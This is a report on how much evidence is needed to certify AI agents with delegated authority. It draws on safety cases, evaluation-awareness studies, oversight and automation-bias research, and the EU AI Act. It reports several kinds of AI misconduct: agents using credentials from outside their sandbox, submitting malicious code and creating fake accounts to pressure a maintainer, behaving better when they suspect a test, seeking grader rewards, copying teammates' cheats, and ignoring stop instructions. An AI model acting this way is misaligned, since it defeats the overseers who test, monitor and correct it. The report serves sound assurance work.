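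Another approach is to make failures more common and then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed that testing a single response per question is misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they asked once, but to 74% when they asked 10,000 times. They then altered a model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This let them estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. But harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a good estimate for one wording may be badly wrong for another.

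*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion. For some of the rarest, its method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. The paper used models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards, and estimated the risk for one fixed prompt at a time. Both of these methods also need access to the model's internals, which a supplier that rents its model from an AI company usually won't have.

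The most practical method for such a supplier may be to replay old work. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write a replacement. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total, and recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before they released GPT-5.4 Thinking. Across several releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of about ten. The method couldn't measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

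The researchers also replayed 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used agents, with another AI model simulating the tools so that live systems were unaffected. A supplier could do the same with last year's 10,000 orders each time it considered a new model. If it checked them all and found no failures, it could put the failure rate below about 1 in 3,300, well under the 1 in 1,000 limit for grant C. But the suppliers in those orders had not yet learned how to fool this agent. The replay is also worthless if the model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently as a result.

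### Where testing can carry the decision

For grants B and C, testing alone can be enough if mistakes cost little and the firm can undo them. A few thousand realistic orders are affordable to run and check, and the supplier can repeat them after every model update. The supplier should still test hostile catalogues separately, because a low average failure rate gives little protection against them.

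The agent's supplier could test grant D with 60,000 simulated orders, but the result would depend on whether the simulation included the unusual contract or dishonest seller that causes a £20,000 loss. Limiting the loss is easier. The payment system could refuse long contracts and hold large orders from new sellers, so that no failure costs more than £2,000. If a monitor also catches half of the remaining failures in time, grant D needs the same 3,000 trials as grant C.

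Such a limit is also easier to verify than the agent's judgment, because ordinary software enforces it. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) likewise recommends pairing the part of a self-driving car that learns with simpler safety systems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Littlewood and Strigini describe a similar approach in Britain's nuclear guidelines. Engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to have other protection.

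A tight enough spending limit can remove the need to test an agent for financial losses. An agent that can spend only £10,000 a year can't waste more than that, however often it fails. But no spending limit contains the harm from a wrong bolt in an aircraft or a leaked drawing. To contain those harms, the supplier has to take away the agent's access or have parts independently inspected before they reach the aircraft.

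Limits can rise as evidence accumulates. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a firm deploys a system in stages and uses its growing safe record to justify each new stage. If losses grow in proportion to order size, a buyer raising the automatic-approval threshold from £500 to £5,000 needs ten times as many clean orders, all placed by the model that will operate under the new threshold.

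## Can an agent's alignment be shown well enough to certify?

A long run of correct test orders is weak evidence if the agent behaves well only because it recognises the test. To certify alignment, an assessor would need to know what the agent does in real work, including when nobody is checking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models, often before release. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines a model as aligned if it reliably acts as people intended and respects the limits they gave it. Nobody can yet show this for AI models in general, and UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment "is not solved". A certificate would have to make a narrower claim, such as that a particular model with particular tools is unlikely to do a particular kind of harm.

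### Kinds of alignment evidence

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | How often the model misbehaves in situations the testers create | Situations they didn't think of, and good behaviour that occurs only in tests |
| Alignment audits | Whether investigators who go looking for problems find any | Whatever they lack the time or access to examine |
| Study of the model's internals | Signs of suspicion or deception that the model doesn't write down | Anything the tools can't yet recognise |
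| Records of past runs | What the model actually did | Incidents that nobody logged or searched for |
| Safety cases | Whether all the evidence together supports a stated claim | A wrong assumption that every part of the case shares |

In a behavioural test, testers give the model a reason and an opportunity to misbehave, then count how often it does. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's own account of its testing, covers areas including impossible tasks, escapes from restricted environments, honesty and self-serving bias. UK AISI created an impossible task by accident when it misconfigured a hacking exercise. The model tried to cheat by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and AISI received a security alert. A similar test for a purchasing agent could set a deadline that only an unapproved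 vendor can meet.

Audits are more open-ended. OpenAI uses AI agents to hunt for misbehaviour in its models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Outside audits vary greatly in depth, even when the same organisation does them:

- In March 2026, the testing nonprofit METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it an unredacted version.
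- In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing.
- In November, METR (2026) published a summary of its test of Mythos 5.2 before release. The test covered how well the model could do AI research and did not assess its alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the text.

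A buyer who reads that METR examined a model should therefore ask what the examination covered. The October review wouldn't reach even the lowest AI Assurance Level, at which auditors test the model themselves. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a wider scope, since it assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

Records are useful only if somebody searches them well. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The scan missed some transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other work. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude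 to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Few of those runs gave the model a chance to break into anything, so four incidents in 481 million transcripts is less reassuring than it sounds. A supplier with only 10,000 orders a year can check all of them.

### Building a safety case

A safety case starts with a claim about a system in a stated use, then breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. It also has to include what would make each claim false. Suppose the supplier wants to run its purchasing agent under grant C, where the agent sends orders of up to £10,000 on its own and reports them afterwards. The main claim is that bad orders of workshop consumables will cost no more than £10,000 over a year, provided the agent's model and permissions don't change.

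| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't exceed its limit or split orders to get around it | Payment settings, and a week of attempts by hired testers | Somebody changes the settings |
| It makes a mistake in at most 1 in 1,000 orders | A clean replay of last year's 10,000 orders | Orders unlike last year's |
| It doesn't knowingly break rules to finish a task | Behavioural tests, the developer's audit and a study of the model's internals | It behaves well only when it suspects a test |
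| People cancel half of the bad orders in time | A trial with planted bad orders | The people reading the reports get busier |

If each bad order costs £2,000, the second and fourth claims together imply a loss of at most £10,000 for the year, and a clean replay would leave some margin. But this limit also depends on the third claim, because an agent that broke rules whenever it expected not to be caught could do well in the replay and still get far more than 1 in 1,000 live orders wrong.

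Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) applies similar reasoning to much larger harms. It makes eight main claims about the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models. The first is that models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", or ways to undermine the company's oversight without its noticing. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because finding no sabotage is reassuring only if the company would have noticed it. Anthropic acknowledges that models may be better at hiding, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which a certification body would be unlikely to count as independent.

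### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 and found that the model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of cases, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. The Mythos result also matters to ordinary buyers because the generally available Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

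The model may consider that it is being tested and reject the idea, or accept it and behave as it would have anyway, so the 96% doesn't measure how often it was putting on an act. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, calls for consistent behavior whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. The figure also needs a comparison with real work. If the model has the same suspicion in 90% of ordinary jobs, its conduct in tests may carry over fairly well, because it is suspicious about as often in both settings. If the rate in ordinary jobs is only 5%, the tests mostly measure how the model acts when it suspects a test.

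Anthropic's own figure is lower because it uses a narrower measure. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored how much awareness of being tested influenced the model's actions. Awareness was linked to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

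Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough to detect whether it is aware of being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's finding that the earlier Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often, at 72%, but disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. An assessor who relied on disclosures would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

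A better method is to change the model's awareness that it is being tested. Researchers look for the internal activity that goes with suspecting a test, weaken or strengthen it, and rerun the test. If the model behaves worse with the suspicion weakened, the original result overstated how well it behaves. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported that removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Apollo Research (2026), the testing organisation where Hobbhahn works, argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals for this reason. A certification body that can only send the model messages has to trust the developer's measurements.

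Suppliers have one advantage over AI laboratories because they can test on real work. An agent can recognise an artificial test from inconsistent data or tools that respond oddly. Under grant B, the purchasing agent drafts real orders from real catalogues, so there is nothing fake to notice. However, the agent may know that a buyer will approve each order. Moving it to grant C removes that approval, and the supplier has no record of how the agent acts without it.

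### What the fall from 39% to 3.1% supports

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in a sandbox (a restricted computing environment) that deliberately had gaps the model could exploit. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.3% for Opus 5.5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

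These are rates per opportunity, and opportunities may be rare in normal work. If one in 100 of the purchasing agent's 10,000 yearly orders left a colleague's password within reach, the agent would misuse about three passwords a year at the 3.1% rate and 39 at the 39% rate. The real number could be quite different, because purchasing isn't much like the sandbox test.

The improvement could come from better training, better recognition of the test, or both. A rough calculation shows how much the explanation depends on the share of scenarios in which awareness of the test prevents misbehaviour. It assumes that such awareness did not prevent misbehaviour in Mythos 5, and that the scenarios Mythos 5.2 recognises as tests are otherwise like the rest.

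| Share of scenarios in which awareness prevents misbehaviour | Rate for Mythos 5.2 if its training were no better than Mythos 5's | Mythos 5.2's true rate without awareness |
|---|---|---|
| 43% | 22% | 5% |
| 96% | 1.6% | 78% |

At 43%, awareness alone would have brought the rate down only to 22%, so most of the improvement would be real. At 96%, awareness could account for all of it. The second case is extreme because it assumes that merely considering the possibility of a test always stops the model from misbehaving. Both shares also come from other tests. It is therefore more likely than not that Mythos 5.2 really breaks out less often, but a certificate shouldn't give 3.1% as its failure rate in deployment.

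### Mythos 5 looked well behaved at first

Mythos 5's behaviour after release can be compared with its developer's tests. When Anthropic released the model in June 2026, it reported that its automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. In July, AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that involved retrieving a piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code.

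The two results are consistent, because an average over many kinds of situation can be low while the rate in one kind is 21%. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the summer's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier system cards. The tests had revealed these tendencies but not how far the model would take them.

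The incident also shows that suspecting a test can make a model behave worse. AISI researchers recreated the exercise in simulation, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar problems.

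Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model recognises that it is being tested, because it may be behaving well for the evaluator. An assessor can therefore be more confident in refusing a certificate than in granting one.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. If the developer and a government laboratory can't settle this, an ordinary certification body is unlikely to.

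### Training can teach a model to please its grader

In much of a modern model's training, the model attempts tasks and a grader, usually another program, scores the results. Developers hope the model learns to do the tasks well, but it might instead learn to work out what the grader rewards. Hobbhahn described models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests and reasoned about what the grader would reward.

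In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether training strengthens this habit. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run and taught each one that its grader would reward one behavior while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions chose the grader's option more often.

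The run included no safety training, so a buyer can't infer from the result how often a finished product would do the same. But more of the same training made the problem worse, which is a reason to expect it. An assessor's test closely resembles the graded tasks a model was trained on. If a purchasing agent has learned to satisfy whoever is scoring it, it will choose certified vendors while the assessor scores it on compliance, then choose the cheapest vendors when its owner's dashboard tracks savings. It would deserve its pass, but the pass would be little evidence of how it behaves for its owner.

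### A certificate for one agent may not hold for a team

Firms increasingly run several agents together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and agents that had started cheating kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

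Suppose an assessor tests a purchasing agent alone and finds that it cheats on 1% of jobs, for example by splitting an order to stay under its limit. The supplier then runs 20 copies, one per workshop, which read each other's notes. When each copy does one job, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If its order goes through and 94% of the others copy it, about 19 agents cheat in that round. Averaged over many rounds, that is 3.4 cheats per round instead of the 0.2 expected from the certified 1% rate.

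Real teams might do better than the one in this example, where every copy sees the trick immediately. A supplier could keep the agents' notes separate, and Vaid's 94% comes from experiments that deliberately exposed agents to cheating. But the certificate would still have to name the team the assessor tested, because adding another firm's agent could void the evidence even if the certified agent stayed the same. A change of teammates should therefore trigger reassessment.

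### Why a login control is easier to certify

When a CMMC assessor checks multi-factor login, the software will work the same way the next day unless somebody changes it. Staff may prepare for the visit, but the login system doesn't behave differently because it is being assessed.

Assessing an AI agent can change how it behaves. A cyber assessor can arrive unannounced to catch careless staff, but a model is harder to surprise because every test reaches it as text, which it can search for signs that it is being tested. Recording the agent's settings in a certificate doesn't solve this, because the same settings can produce different conduct in a test and in real use. Alignment evidence may therefore be wrong on the day the assessor collects it, and it also goes out of date, as cyber evidence does.

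### When mixed evidence might be enough

Developers reply that they can decide to use a model without proof of alignment, by combining imperfect evidence into a judgment about risk. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk that the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions "very low, but not fully negligible". After the hacking incidents, Anthropic raised its rating from very low to low, and kept that rating for Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz, who reviews the company's system cards in detail, tentatively agreed, though he complained that such ratings ultimately depend on "vibes".

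The change in rating can support either side. The company revised its rating in response to bad news, as an honest assessor should. But only real intrusions revealed that the earlier rating had been too confident, and a certificate issued in June would have been based on the earlier evidence.

Combined evidence proves less when its parts can fail for the same reason. Suppose an assessor initially thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent would break rules when it expected to get away with it. An honest agent always passes the assessor's tests, while a rule-breaker passes each one 30% of the time. If the tests are independent, two passes lower the assessor's estimate to about 0.5%. If the rule-breaker instead recognises tests, and so passes both 90% of the time, two passes lower it only to about 4.5%. A third behavioural test of the same kind would hardly help. Evidence from the model's internals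 or from real orders could help more, because an agent's ability to recognise tests is less likely to spoil it.

Whether 4.5% is acceptable depends on what the agent may do. Anthropic called its Mythos Preview the "best-aligned model" it had released, yet also thought it probably posed the greatest alignment risk, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of that model's system card. A more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves, and so can a model with more authority. If the payment system stops the purchasing agent at £20,000 a month and somebody reviews the orders monthly, a 4.5% chance of losing the whole amount is an expected loss of about £900. Many suppliers would accept that in return for a month of purchasing work. The same 4.5% is much harder to accept if the agent can send controlled drawings to vendors, because the supplier can't get a leaked drawing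 back.

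## Does human oversight count as evidence?

If a firm can't show that its agent is aligned, it can have people check the agent's work instead. Many rules accept this, including EASA's suggestion for AI tools and MIL-STD-882E's lighter demands on software that only advises. British data protection law similarly requires extra safeguards when a firm makes significant decisions about people without "meaningful human involvement", according to *Meaningful human involvement* from the ICO, the country's privacy regulator.

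Green (2021) made the main argument against this trade. He surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. As a result, the policies create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm. Green wanted agencies to submit empirical evidence that their form of oversight works for public review before they adopt an algorithm. Later studies mostly support his conclusion about people's performance, although the results vary a lot with what people are checking.

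A firm may not realise that its oversight is nominal. The ICO gives the example of an employer whose hiring manager weighs one candidate's answers but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. The ICO spoke to 30 employers and found that many were probably making hiring decisions without meaningful human involvement, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

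### Four kinds of oversight

| Kind | What a buyer does | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| Approving before an action | Signs each order | Time to read the order, information about its effects, the skill to spot a wrong part, and the power to refuse |
| Monitoring during the work | Watches orders as the agent places them | Attention, and a display that makes unusual orders stand out |
| Interrupting | Halts the agent after a few odd orders | A stop control that works whatever the agent does, and time to use it |
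| Undoing | Cancels orders or returns goods | Complete records, a cooperative vendor, and harm that somebody can reverse |

Grant B relies on approval. Grant C relies mostly on undoing orders, because the buyer first sees an order in a report after it has been placed. Grant D also needs monitoring and interruption. A supplier has to test the kind of oversight it relies on, because a buyer who spots wrong bolts on an order form may still miss them in a scrolling list of 200 orders.

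Approval often fails because the person approving lacks information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31 the request didn't make the effect clear, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. A buyer who sees only an order number and a total has the same problem.

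Refusing a request may not stop an agent either. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent kept trying other routes, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Interruption can fail outright, as in a case Yan (2026) describes in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* A safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Because an agent may not follow a typed instruction, a dependable stop control has to cut off its access from outside.

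### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. Some of the clearest measurements come from medicine, where researchers can compare doctors' judgments with a known right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

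AI advice can still do more good than harm. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions alone, then again after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

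The physicians were most likely to give up a correct answer when the AI was wrong but its sources seemed to support it. When they thought none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, they kept their own correct one in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. The gap is large, though the samples are small. An AI purchasing agent that attached an official-looking certificate to an order for the wrong bolts might mislead a buyer in the same way.

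*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a much lower rate of automation bias. Pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors worse. However, the 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. By a similar measure, the rate for Chanda and colleagues' physicians was only 3%. An assessor should ask what share of the agent's errors people catch, because errors are always a small share of all decisions when the agent is usually right.

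### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve too many requests stop paying close attention to them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that the agent's user also has to both supervise the agent and get their own work done.

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the requests are probably for harmless commands. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they are willing to object when they have something substantial to read.

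To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, one permission request was secretly a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to make automatic checks the default. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than people at work. But even if people at work caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss nearly half.

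Yan's participants, 113 people from outside the software industry, did better with everyday tasks. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the excessive ones. They spent about 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or eight seconds each. Approving some of the excessive actions may have been sensible. For example, 88% of this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it announce their trip in public.

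Yan let another group set standing rules in advance, which reduced the number of requests. Most of these rules required the assistant to ask before acting, and participants then approved 67% of the excessive actions it asked about. Participants reported a strong sense of control under every design, including this one, so an overseer's confidence is poor evidence that the oversight works.

In a working firm, agents' output can also grow faster than the number of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers rose by only 50%, so each reviewer's load doubled.

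| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests that drew a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer left comments in about as many reviews as before, and handled the extra work by approving twice as many changes without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Perhaps much of the lost review had been unnecessary, or the AI reviewers made up for it. He and colleagues caution that reversals are a coarse measure that misses many defects.

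Asking for more approvals can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model of a reviewer who gets tired. It didn't test real people, but the result fits the drop that Anthropic measured. A buyer who sees only the 20 riskiest orders of the day may stop more bad ones than one who has to sign all 200. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

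### Planting errors to measure the catch rate

A supplier can measure its buyers much as Anthropic measured its testers. Suppose it plants 50 bad orders in the approval queue and sets the payment system to block any that the buyers approve. The buyers know such tests happen, but not which orders are planted. They catch 41 of the 50, or 82%.

The true catch rate could be higher or lower, because 50 is a small sample. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty in a proportion, is:

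(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.82, n is 50, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives a range of 69% to 90%, so the buyers may miss from one in ten to nearly one in three bad orders.

This uncertainty affects how much the supplier has to test the agent. Under the earlier figures for the tolerable failure rate, grant B requires 600 clean test orders if buyers miss 10% of bad orders, about 1,080 if they miss the measured 18%, and about 1,850 at the pessimistic end of the range. A cautious supplier would run 1,850 test orders or plant more errors to narrow the range. With 200 planted errors and the same 82% catch rate, the range for the catch rate narrows to between 76% and 87%.

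The average can also hide the errors that matter most:

| Planted error | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong price | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong quantity | 20 | 17 |
| Wrong grade of bolt | 10 | 4 |

These buyers are excellent at checking prices, but they missed more than half of the wrong bolts. Ten bolts are too few for a firm conclusion, since the catch rate for bolts alone could be anywhere from 17% to 69%.

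The supplier has to make the test resemble ordinary work. If it planted all 50 errors among two weeks' orders, about one order in eight would be bad, and the buyers would soon check more carefully than usual. Spreading the errors over six months would reduce that to one in a hundred, but the supplier would wait much longer for results. It should plant some late in the day, when buyers are tired, and copy mistakes the agent has made, because invented ones may be too obvious. It should also count the good orders that buyers refuse, because a buyer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors without being able to tell good orders from bad.

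### Other records, and rehearsals

Approval logs are easier to use than tests with planted errors, and they can expose bad oversight, but they can't prove that oversight is good. If checking an order against the parts list takes two minutes, a buyer who approves an order every eight seconds isn't checking them. A buyer who takes two minutes per order may not be checking them either, because they could be spending that time on something else, such as email.

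A supplier can also compare its buyers' refusal rate with the agent's error rate. Suppose a careful review of old drafts finds that 2% were wrong, but buyers refused only 0.3%. Even if every refusal was justified, buyers caught only 15% of the wrong drafts. Without the error rate, a low refusal rate could mean either that the agent is good or that buyers are inattentive.

The supplier needs to rehearse interrupting the agent and undoing its actions. It could have a buyer stop the agent without warning on a busy afternoon, then record how long the agent took to halt and how many queued orders still went out. Starting the drill with a suspicious order, instead of a phone call telling the buyer to press the button, would also test whether anybody notices the problem. To test reversal, the supplier could try to cancel a sample of real orders and record how much money came back. A rehearsal with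 a friendly vendor may overstate how much money can be recovered, since a dishonest vendor would not want to refund anything. Reversal can't count as a safeguard against leaked drawings.

### Automated monitors

Software can check every action without fatigue. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in its study, and its performance didn't decline in longer sessions. But a monitor also needs evidence that it works, including tests against people trying to fool it. When Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples, the check missed 12% of them, and it still missed 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

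Adding human review to a monitor may catch few extra errors. In Anthropic's study, the monitor let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught six of these, but would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the monitor's. A supplier should therefore plant errors that get past its monitor and measure how many its buyers catch.

Automation doesn't necessarily relieve the reviewers either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed software developers and found no support for the claim that AI review eliminates their difficulties with the volume of reviews, although its correlations can't show cause and effect. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Despite the testers' poor results, that is reasonable if such requests are rare enough for people to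 read them properly.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make human oversight compulsory for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the current official text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
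- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anybody acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate. The second check adds less assurance if the same blurred photograph misleads both people.

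Article 14 also requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This comes close to tying assurance to autonomy, but it doesn't require stronger proof that the oversight works as autonomy increases. The article sets no minimum rate for catching errors and doesn't require overseers to be tested with planted ones. It requires providers to enable overseers to be aware of automation bias, which is much easier than getting them to resist it. The overseers usually work for the deployer, the organisation using the system, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier) describes this division of responsibility as asymmetric.

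Article 14 was not yet in force for these systems in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. An agent that buys workshop materials would probably fall outside both groups.

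High-risk systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private firm that turned off human approval in an older system might argue that the system was still exempt because only a setting had changed.

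## Should the evidence required rise with delegated authority?

Article 14 ties human oversight to a system's autonomy but doesn't require stronger evidence as autonomy increases. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* does, but as a design axiom, not a proven result. There are good arguments for this rule, provided that the evidence required depends on what an agent is allowed to do and how much damage it could cause, not on its autonomy alone. Some kinds of authority are still too dangerous to grant on any evidence now available, and restricting an agent is often easier than proving that it is safe.

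### Why a freer agent should need more evidence

When people stop checking an agent's work, more of its errors turn into losses. If buyers catch nine in ten bad orders, removing their review multiplies losses by ten. But if they catch only 14%, as the testers did in Anthropic's coding study, removing it raises losses by 16%, so the supplier needs nearly as much evidence with an approver as without one.

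Scrutiny also takes substantial resources. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. A firm that can't check everything thoroughly should start where it could lose the most, but that works only if it ranks the risks correctly. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, and by August 2026 it had decided to cover many more. A firm should therefore spot-check some of its low-ranked agents too.

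The prospect of more authority also gives suppliers a reason to produce evidence. *Soei* (2026) proposes five levels for coding agents, which an agent earns and can lose. An agent that only suggests code needs no evidence, but one that releases code by itself needs, among other things, signed records of where each piece came from and a log that others can replay. If moving the purchasing agent from grant B to grant C would save £40,000 a year in staff time, the supplier can justify paying for the tests that C requires.

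The same reward tempts suppliers to produce whatever evidence will pass. *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) warns that tests written by an agent aren't automatically strong evidence. Someone who doesn't benefit from a pass should choose the tests.

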